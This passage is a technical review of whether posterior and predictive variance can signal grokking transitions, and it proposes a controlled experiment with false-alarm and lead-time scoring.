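| 1 and 3 | yes, yes | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 15 | yes, yes | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 1 and −1 | yes, no | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
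| 5 and −5 | yes, no | 0.693 | 0.040 | 0.653 |

The same increase in logit size cuts epistemic uncertainty by about 95% when the samples agree, but makes it about six times higher when they disagree. Growing logits could therefore exaggerate the disagreement between samples that have memorised different answers, then make it fall faster once the samples begin to agree. This effect could explain part of the uncertainty peak in Qchohi and Rossi's transformer.

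Variance has the same weakness. For two answers and a small spread, Rosso and colleagues give the approximation

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{probability}] \approx \big[\pi(1-\pi)\big]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\text{logit}]$$

where π is the predicted probability. If π moves from 0.5 to 0.99 and the logits vary as much as before, the variance of the probability becomes about 640 times smaller. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's variance by its mean probability. In the two-answer case this removes one of the two factors of π(1 − π), so the variance still shrinks about 25-fold. The correction also made little difference in a test on hospital records, where the score had to separate newborns from intensive-care patients. The chance of ranking a newborn as more uncertain rose from 0.750 to 0.753.

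The posterior variance of the weights can grow even while the predictions look more certain. In the Laplace approximation, a training example with predicted probability π contributes curvature in proportion to π(1 − π). As the predicted probabilities on the training data approach 0 or 1, this curvature vanishes and the weight variance grows.

### How large the outputs become

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that this kind of growth dominates training once a network fits its training set. They trained a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the weight updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity with that direction reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment.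 Scaling up the logits lowers the training loss because the correct answers already have the largest logits, but it does not change which answer the network predicts. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, increasing every weight by 10% makes the logits 33% larger.

Logits can keep growing in a network that never generalises. With 40% of the pairs used for training and no weight decay, the perceptron's test accuracy stayed at chance. The correct logits grew so much larger than the others that rounding removed the other answers from the softmax sum. The loss then became exactly zero, and the correct answers stopped producing a gradient. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, the same perceptron grokked.

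Those two runs would make a good test of an uncertainty measure because they share an architecture and a training set, but only one generalises. The modified softmax also changes the probabilities, so the comparison would have to use the samples' top answers or put both sets of outputs on a common scale. No known published study has measured uncertainty in such a pair.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) presents a corrected loss function that avoids the rounding error. With this loss, the correct answer's lead over all the others combined levelled off near 18.4 under weight decay and the usual optimiser settings, but kept rising without weight decay. If there are only two possible answers, a lead of 18.4 leaves an entropy of about 0.0000002 nats.

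The standard loss function fails at a gap of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues found that the gap then repeatedly dropped and rebounded, so an uncertainty curve from such a run could contain peaks caused by rounding. Some of these events are harmful, and in one task without weight decay, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%.

Researchers can check for the effect of output scale without retraining. They can record how often the samples' top answers differ, since multiplying the logits cannot change that. They can also rescale the logits at every checkpoint to keep the average gap constant, then recompute the uncertainty. Prieto and colleagues designed an optimiser that removes the scaling part of each update, but it is a poor control here. It reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps on one task, eliminating the plateau that researchers want to study.

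### Larger weights and smaller learning rates

Growth in the weights can still make the sampled networks' top answers more alike without any improvement in generalisation. IVON adds noise whose absolute size changes slowly. Noise of 0.1 disturbs a weight of 1 by 10%, but a weight of 2 by only 5%. If all the weights double, the sampled networks will agree more often, although the mean network's answers stay the same.

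Weight growth could also explain the fall in uncertainty in Qchohi and Rossi's transformer, because their IVON runs used very little weight decay, which left the weights fairly free to grow. Plotting the size of the weights alongside the uncertainty would test this, as would repeating the measurement with dropout, whose noise grows in proportion to the weights.

The learning-rate schedule also matters. Rosso and colleagues used dropout to measure uncertainty in a small image transformer throughout training. They trained it once for 200 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate and once for 1,000 epochs with a constant one. The uncertainty curves differed in shape and in how quickly they settled. If uncertainty falls while the learning rate is falling, a run with a constant rate is needed to tell whether the schedule caused the drop.

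### Wider networks that agree more

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that epistemic uncertainty falls as networks get larger, an effect Fellaji and Pennerath had described in 2024 without explaining it. He trained ensembles of ten perceptrons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using progressively wider hidden layers. He also tested them on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

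| Width relative to the smallest | Accuracy on digits | Mean epistemic uncertainty, digits | Mean epistemic uncertainty, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 |
| 8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 |

As network width increased from 4 to 128, uncertainty on digits more than halved while accuracy fell slightly. An uncertainty threshold of 0.02 would classify the width-8 network, but not the width-4 network, as having passed a transition, although their accuracies differ by only 0.06 percentage points.

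Kirsch's explanation starts from ensembles of ensembles. Suppose single networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, so their predictions have a variance of 0.16. Averages over groups of 16 such networks have a variance of only 0.01. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but comparing the group averages doesn't show the disagreement within each group. Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like one of these groups, because each layer averages over many units.

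He demonstrated the grouping effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Disagreement between groups on unfamiliar photographs fell as the groups grew, partly because there were fewer groups. To a first approximation, averaging over 12 networks divides the variance by 12, and estimating it from only two groups roughly halves it again. The same collapse appeared in a toy regression, which avoids this problem by using ten groups at every size, and in random forests, which are not neural networks.

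The evidence that single networks contain hidden ensembles is weaker. Kirsch took one perceptron of width 64 and searched for ten sub-networks that each fitted the training data but used different weights. Their epistemic uncertainty was 0.015 on digits, compared with 0.010 for ten separately trained networks of that width, and 0.086 on clothing, compared with 0.114. The search rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. In larger image models, including ResNets and a vision transformer, Kirsch split the output by image region instead. Those results were mixed, and rescaling the logits changed which method did better. He says the experiments fit his explanation but do not prove it.

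The measure remained just as informative as uncertainty fell with width. The chance that a random clothing image had higher epistemic uncertainty than a random digit rose slightly, from 82.4% to 84.8%. Because uncertainty depends on width, its absolute levels are comparable only between networks of the same width. This effect cannot cause a drop during a training run, where width is fixed, but it can make applying a small network's threshold to a larger one misleading.

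Whether epistemic uncertainty rises or falls with model size also varies. In Rosso and colleagues' experiments, larger ResNets had higher epistemic uncertainty under IVON but not under dropout. In vision transformers measured with dropout, epistemic uncertainty fell slowly with size, by at most about 37% for a tenfold increase in the number of weights.

### More data, at different rates

Rosso and colleagues mainly studied how uncertainty changes with the size of the training set. They fitted power laws in which uncertainty is proportional to *N*<sup>γ</sup> for *N* training examples. Doubling the data halves the uncertainty if γ = −1, but reduces it by only 13% if γ = −0.2.

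| Method and task | Epistemic uncertainty as the training set grew |
|---|---|
| Laplace approximation on a small two-class problem | Approached γ = −1 for every prior tested |
| Dropout, ensembles or posterior sampling on image classification | Generally followed power laws, with exponents that depended on the set-up |
| Dropout on ResNets trained to seek flat regions of the loss | Rose |
| Dropout on a small GPT-2 trained on addition modulo 97 | Fell clearly only after long training, with a slight rise at the largest size |
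| Laplace approximation on a fine-tuned language model, Phi-2 | Stayed flat |

They found no way to predict the exponents, which varied with design choices such as the learning-rate schedule. They suggest that uncertainty rose in some ResNets because flatter regions contain a wider variety of functions. For Phi-2, they suggest that the fine-tuning dataset was too small to matter compared with the huge amount of text used in pretraining.

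Uncertainty therefore normally falls gradually with more data, even without a transition. When runs use different amounts of data, a departure from the power law is a better sign of a transition than a lower value.

The GPT-2 experiment is the closest to grokking. Rosso and colleagues trained networks on between 5% and 90% of the addition table for 10,000 epochs, and suggest a link with grokking because the pattern appeared so late. Plotting test accuracy for the same runs would test this. If accuracy was low in the networks trained on little data and high in those trained on more, but both groups fell on the same straight line, then uncertainty did not mark the boundary between them.

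### Agreement on a wrong rule

Weight samples can also agree on a false rule. Suppose a network learns subtraction modulo 97 only from pairs in which the first number is at least as large as the second. The rule "take the difference and ignore its sign" fits every training example, but for 3 − 5 it gives 2 instead of 95. If every weight sample applies this rule with full confidence, epistemic uncertainty on the remaining pairs falls to zero even though every prediction is wrong. Grokking experiments usually choose their training pairs at random, which makes this mistake unlikely, but real-world training sets often have gaps of this kind.

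Uncertainty fell without better generalisation when Kirsch showed images of clothing to networks that could answer only with a digit. Every answer was wrong, yet the wider networks disagreed with one another about half as much as the narrowest ones. Balabanov and Linander's language models also agreed closely on many wrong answers to science questions.

Misleading features can have a similar effect. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes an ensemble of linear models trained on images of Japanese characters. Adding a patch that revealed the label sharply lowered the models' average entropy, and a pixel analysis showed that the models relied heavily on the patch. Average entropy is the aleatoric part of uncertainty, so the experiment shows false confidence about the characters but does not measure agreement between models.

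Separately trained networks may be too similar to reveal such mistakes. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) examined which pixels influenced each member of an ensemble trained on digits, and found little diversity in the features they used. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

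Qchohi and Rossi's experiments may include a case where uncertainty fell without better generalisation. Epistemic uncertainty dropped in networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, but on the hardest test, IVON's accuracy was competitive only when the networks were trained on the largest shares of the inputs. If uncertainty on that test also dropped with smaller shares, the networks trained on them agreed more without solving the task.

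Detecting a mistake that all the predictions share requires labels, but a few can be enough. If 30 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the error rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. The sample should come from the inputs the network will be used on and include cases where a plausible shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

### A representation that collapsed without grokking

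*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) found a similar failure in another internal signal, the spectral entropy of a network's last hidden layer. Spectral entropy is 1 if the layer's activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. Unlike posterior variance, it describes how one network's activations differ between inputs and involves no distribution over weights.

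In ten transformers that learned addition modulo 97, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time of grokking. For their 128-dimensional layer, that is equivalent to a drop from 44 equally active directions to 19. An alarm triggered by a rapid fall in entropy went off before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. Blending each input's activations with a little of another's, which hinders the fall in entropy, delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps.

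Truong and colleagues then trained a multilayer perceptron and a transformer on addition modulo 41. Both fitted the training set within 500 steps, and the transformer grokked at about step 1,600. The perceptron's test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, even though its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, a much larger drop than in the successful transformers. Its activity had concentrated in a few directions that were almost unrelated to the periodic patterns used to solve modular addition.

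Truong and colleagues conclude that the collapse is not sufficient for generalisation, and suggest that the perceptron lacked a helpful architecture. Prieto and colleagues' perceptrons grokked modular addition, so the architecture alone does not rule out grokking. Comparing a perceptron that groks with one that does not would be a cleaner control than comparing a perceptron with a transformer.

The proposed threshold of 0.609 is also less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. It is the average spectral entropy at the moment of grokking, so some runs must grok while their entropy is still above it. In a repeat with five seeds, three runs grokked above the threshold.

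### Transitions that the measure missed

The same signal also missed real transitions. When Truong and colleagues trained ten transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, all ten grokked, but the signal appeared beforehand in only five. They attribute the misses to the detection rule, which required a fall of more than 0.05 over 1,000 steps. These networks grokked after only 4,380 steps on average, which left little time to detect such a fall. A shorter window might detect more of the transitions, but it would also pick up more random fluctuations.

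Predictive variance could also miss a transition if the samples are near-copies of one network, because their predictions would barely differ even before the transition. No published grokking run is known to show this, but the Phi-2 curves show that a variance measure can stay flat as the training data changes.

Networks can also lose the ability to generalise. Truong and colleagues cite Prakash and Martin (2025), who trained a small network on 1,000 digit images for about ten million steps. Test accuracy rose and then, much later, collapsed, while training accuracy remained perfect. Several competing measures did not detect the collapse. Truong and colleagues' runs lasted at most 50,000 steps, so they could not test spectral entropy on this kind of collapse. In all ten of their main runs, spectral entropy continued to fall slowly after grokking.

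## Testing variance as a warning signal

Truong and colleagues' spectral-entropy signal failed when they tested it on a network that never grokked. No known study has tested posterior or predictive variance in a comparable way during training. To design such a test, researchers would first have to decide what the signal is for.

### Marker, detector or forecast

A retrospective marker helps a researcher date a transition in a finished run, so lead time doesn't matter, and the researcher can smooth the curve using data from both sides of the transition. The signal only has to change close to the transition, in a way that it doesn't in runs that never generalise.

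A detector uses only the data collected so far to show that a transition is happening now. It is useful when nobody has test labels, and its alarm may come slightly late. Researchers should report how late the alarm comes, how many transitions the detector misses and how often it gives false alarms.

A forecast must come early enough for someone to act on it, have a low false-alarm rate, and give more warning than the best rule based on the loss.

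All three uses require a rule, fixed in advance, for when a transition has occurred. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained perceptrons on modular arithmetic. Of the 356 completed runs, 301 grokked with a threshold of 85% test accuracy, 297 with 95% and 287 with 99%. An alarm in any of the 14 runs that reached 85% but not 99% would be correct under the lowest threshold and false under the highest.

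The rule for dating the transition can affect lead times even more. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained transformers to track how deeply brackets were nested. One run first reached 98% test accuracy at step 900, but did not hold it for three consecutive checks until step 11,900. Xu's warning signal triggered at step 900, so its lead time is zero if the first crossing counts as the transition, and 11,000 steps under Xu's stricter rule.

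### A benchmark of 466 grokking runs

The fullest worked protocol so far comes from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. It is a single-author preprint, and none of its probes measures posterior or predictive variance, but its scoring rules would suit any signal:

1. Define the transition as the first time a run passes a fixed level of performance. A level relative to the run's own best result is unsafe, because one late outlier can move it.
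2. Allow the signal one alarm per run, based only on data logged up to that step. An alarm after the transition earns no lead time, and a transition without an alarm is a miss.
3. Count false alarms in negative runs, where the transition never comes.
4. Choose the threshold on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the negatives. Then freeze it and score new runs once.

Howe also separates negative runs by why they did not generalise. Some might have generalised with more training, so an alarm in one of them could be correct but early. Others cannot generalise, for example because Howe removed the data the ability depends on, so an alarm in one of these is clearly false.

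The first half of the benchmark contains 466 runs of transformers on modular arithmetic and perceptrons on handwritten digits. Howe's interventions in some of these runs changed the time of generalisation by up to 100-fold. On the digits, a combination of signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in the runs that could not generalise. But when an intervention held the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) at values where ordinary runs never generalise, both the combination and the weight norm alone lost their lead.

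On the algorithmic tasks, no signal met the 5% limit. The negatives included networks that had the right internal structure but could not generalise, and these networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their transitions. The variance studies use the same kind of task, so they may have the same problem.

A label-free probe based on the spectrum of the network's internal representations gave a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but it gave false alarms when Howe tested it on new negative runs. It had responded mostly to the interventions rather than to approaching generalisation. Uncertainty measures could fail in the same way if the runs that generalise also differ in sample size, learning rate or weight decay.

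### Forecasting an ability in small language models

The second half of the benchmark shows why researchers must report lead time alongside accuracy. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes repeat. The runs differed only in their random seed. Each network formed induction heads and learned to copy repeated text at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

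Before that, each network formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known building block of induction. Howe set the alarm to trigger when this head's score passed a threshold. Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, whose threshold was chosen in hindsight to give the best result.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of the transition | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
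| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss alarm and the attention-head alarm both put the runs in almost the correct order, but the attention-head alarm came before the transition, while the loss alarm came after it had started. The correlation alone would not have shown this difference.

Howe then predicted that each transition would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all 10 new runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different language. It would have failed at other training speeds, because halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times longer. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the transition, and a prediction based on this covered all five runs in a further test.

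The attention-head alarm failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying. It gave false alarms in all ten runs where the model could not learn to copy. These disappeared when the alarm also required a simultaneous early improvement in copying. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 negative runs when using alarms suited to each language. Howe recorded the predictions in advance in a public code repository, but not with an independent registry.

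### Rival signals and their controls

Variance also has to compete with signals that researchers have already tracked through grokking.

| Source | Signal | Labels needed | Reported lead | Runs that did not grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Curvature of the loss | Training | 200 to 112,000 steps | One for each task in the main experiments |
| Golwala | Separation of classes inside the network | Held-out | 950 steps on average, 8 seeds | None scored |
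| Wang and colleagues | Changes in the distribution of outputs | Training | Median of 1,068 steps | 12, with alarms in half |
| Notsawo and colleagues | Early oscillations in training loss | Training | Measured in the first 400 steps | Included, but without an alarm rule |

Xu measures curvature by taking one gradient step on each of two batches, then returning to the starting weights and taking the steps in the opposite order. Both orders end at the same weights if the loss has no curvature, so the distance between the endpoints can measure curvature. The method gives a warning when this distance exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

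The longest lead, 112,000 steps, came from a transformer that translated short commands into sequences of actions. Xu found that lead time grew slightly faster than the time to grokking, with an exponent of 1.18 across 11 runs of this task. An alarm at step 1,000 in every run would give an exponent of about 1.21, because subtracting 1,000 steps removes a larger share of the shorter times, so Xu's exponent does not show that the alarm gives much information about when grokking will happen. In the bracket task at one learning rate, the network with the earliest alarm was the last to grok. The alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and grokking followed at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

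Xu's lead-time tables list only runs that grokked. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well above the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. Stronger evidence links the signal to the mechanism of grokking. Suppressing the part of each update that lay outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented grokking in every type of task Xu tested.

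*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) divides the distance between the centres of different classes by the spread within each class, both measured in the network's last hidden layer. An alarm based on this ratio came before grokking in all eight seeds of the main experiment, while an alarm based on weight norm came about 450 steps after it. But when 40% of the data was used for training, the ratio's alarm was 500 steps late. The ratio requires labels for held-out inputs, so held-out loss is the natural comparison, but Golwala did not include it among the baselines.

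Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, come closest to reporting what is needed to judge a warning signal. They recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for 100 training examples, fitted a linear model to how the distribution of these values changed over a short period, and measured the linear model's error. The distribution is across examples in one network, not across weight samples. On new seeds, the alarm came before grokking in four of the five runs that grokked and gave false alarms in six of the 12 that did not.

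A lower threshold detected all five transitions but gave false alarms in 92% of the negatives. On an earlier set of seeds, the original rule gave almost no alarms. Weight norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs much better than the linear model's highest error did. In a pool of 22 runs, a randomly chosen grokking run scored higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking one 98% of the time on weight norm and 41% of the time on the linear model's highest error. But in a timing test that aimed for equal false-alarm rates, weight norm gave no alarms, while the linear model's error detected 75% of transitions with a median lead of about 274 steps.

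In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) addressed whether a network will generalise, but not when. They varied the learning rate and weight decay and found that oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps followed a similar pattern to validation accuracy at step 10,000. The chosen settings could explain both the oscillations and the accuracy, so a stricter test would compare runs with identical settings but different seeds and outcomes.

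Howe writes that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived a spectral heat capacity as an early-warning indicator and examined it in four kinds of transition. Howe also notes that they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with baselines, so their indicator cannot yet be ranked against the others.

### When to read a signal

A signal used as a retrospective marker can also mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, the July 2026 audit, examined the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions they use. In perceptrons trained on modular arithmetic, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value, and it kept falling for at least 10,000 more steps. Two groups of networks had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking but later settled at about 42 and 12, so comparing them at grokking would have missed the difference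 in their final ranks.

The timing also depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the fall in rank had occurred by the time of grokking. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations, reduced this to 25%. A variance measure could also fall early in one architecture and late in another, so researchers should keep recording it until it levels off and retest its timing whenever the architecture changes.

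### How many runs are enough

A signal with no false alarms in a few negative runs may still have a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Negative runs, none with a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate (95% one-sided bound) |
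|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

Howe requires at least five negatives in each set of runs. Five are enough to prevent some obvious errors but far too few to establish a 5% rate. Even the 33 negatives are compatible with a rate of almost 9%. That figure assumes future negatives resemble the ones Howe made, but the trap language shows how much a new kind of negative can matter.

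When samples are small, trying many signals raises the chance that a useless one passes by luck. Suppose researchers try 20 useless signals, each of which gives a false alarm in half of all negative runs. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four negative runs without a false alarm. If the signals are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 72%. A confirmation test on new runs would expose most of these lucky results, as one did with Howe's spectral probe.

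Having few successful runs causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues' detection rate of four out of five has a 95% confidence interval of 28% to over 99%, and their false-alarm rate of six out of 12 has an interval of 21% to 79%.

### Scoring the variance studies

Neither study that tracked a variance measure through a transition provides enough information to calculate a false-alarm rate or a typical lead time.

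| Requirement | Qchohi and Rossi, epistemic uncertainty | Salah and Yevick, dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during training | Yes | Yes |
| Label-free | Partly: the prompts contain solved examples | No |
| Fixed rule for the transition | A threshold, with no value given for the transformer | No |
| Fixed alarm rule | No | No |
| Lead time | Only that the peak comes before the threshold | No |
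| False alarms in negative runs | No | No |
| Comparison with a loss rule | No | No |

Salah and Yevick's variance could mark the transition in retrospect, but it may add no information beyond the accuracy curve. Qchohi and Rossi have a stronger case for a label-free detector, because the collapse in uncertainty does not follow automatically from accuracy. Neither result has yet been tested as a forecast.

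Qchohi and Rossi may already have most of the negative runs they need. They trained 72 networks with IVON on 128 tasks or fewer, too few to reach high accuracy on new tasks. If they saved uncertainty throughout those runs, they could choose an alarm rule and count its false alarms without training more networks. Comparing each run's uncertainty with its own earlier values would avoid much of the confounding from sample size.

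### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train many small networks on one task and measure their uncertainty on the same unlabelled inputs at every checkpoint. It could use modular addition with IVON and three groups of 80 runs:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, with settings where most seeds grok but some do not | Shows whether the signal separates different outcomes under the same settings |
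| Random training labels | Lets the network memorise but gives it no rule to learn |
| Settings where outputs keep growing but test accuracy stays at chance | Tests whether greater confidence causes false alarms |

The random-label group is especially important because in Qchohi and Rossi's linear model the label-free uncertainty would be exactly the same with random labels. For the other groups, Kataria's results suggest weight decay settings to try. Nearly all perceptrons grokked when weight decay was 1 or higher, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Pilot runs would have to find equivalent settings for IVON.

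Researchers would use 20 runs from each group to set the alarm rule and keep 60 for a single final test. If 60 negative runs of one kind produce no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for that kind is just under 5%. The alarm could be triggered when epistemic uncertainty has stayed below half its previous peak for three checkpoints in a row, provided that the peak was above a minimum height. The minimum prevents small fluctuations from triggering an alarm early in training, when the samples barely disagree.

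The experiment should record when test loss starts to fall and when test accuracy rises above 95% and stays there. A variance alarm between these two points would be a useful way to detect the transition without labels, but it would not predict the start of the transition.

The same runs should provide several baselines, each with its own threshold and the same limit on false alarms:

- Training loss, which also needs no new labels.
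- Confidence, measured as the mean probability of the top answer when the mean weights make the predictions. If it gives equally early warning, drawing weight samples adds nothing.
- Weight norm, which takes almost no computation.
- A fixed training step, to show whether an alarm contains any information about the individual run.
- Test loss, to show how much warning someone with labels would have.

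Saving each sample's top answer and IVON's standard deviations would help explain any fall in uncertainty. Repeating the experiment with dropout or an ensemble would show whether the result depends on the approximate posterior.

This would not take much computing power. Golwala measured 3.31 milliseconds per training step for a small transformer. At that speed, a run of 150,000 steps (Kataria's limit) takes about 8 minutes, and 240 runs take 33 hours. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) reports similar training speeds for IVON and AdamW, but Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 timings suggest allowing up to 25% more time, for a total of up to 41 hours.

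Measuring uncertainty with 16 weight samples on 1,000 inputs requires 16,000 predictions. A training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per example as a prediction, so each measurement takes about as much as ten training steps on batches of 512. Measuring every 100 steps would therefore add about 10%, for a total of roughly 45 hours on one graphics processor. Inefficient code could raise this considerably, since Golwala's class-separation measure added 41% to training time at the same frequency.

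The same design would take far more compute with Qchohi and Rossi's transformer. Their 240 final networks took about 6,000 accelerator-hours, or 25 each, so another 240 would take about the same, before any extra measurements. Researchers could run the small experiment first and repeat it with the transformer only if uncertainty gives more warning than the baselines.
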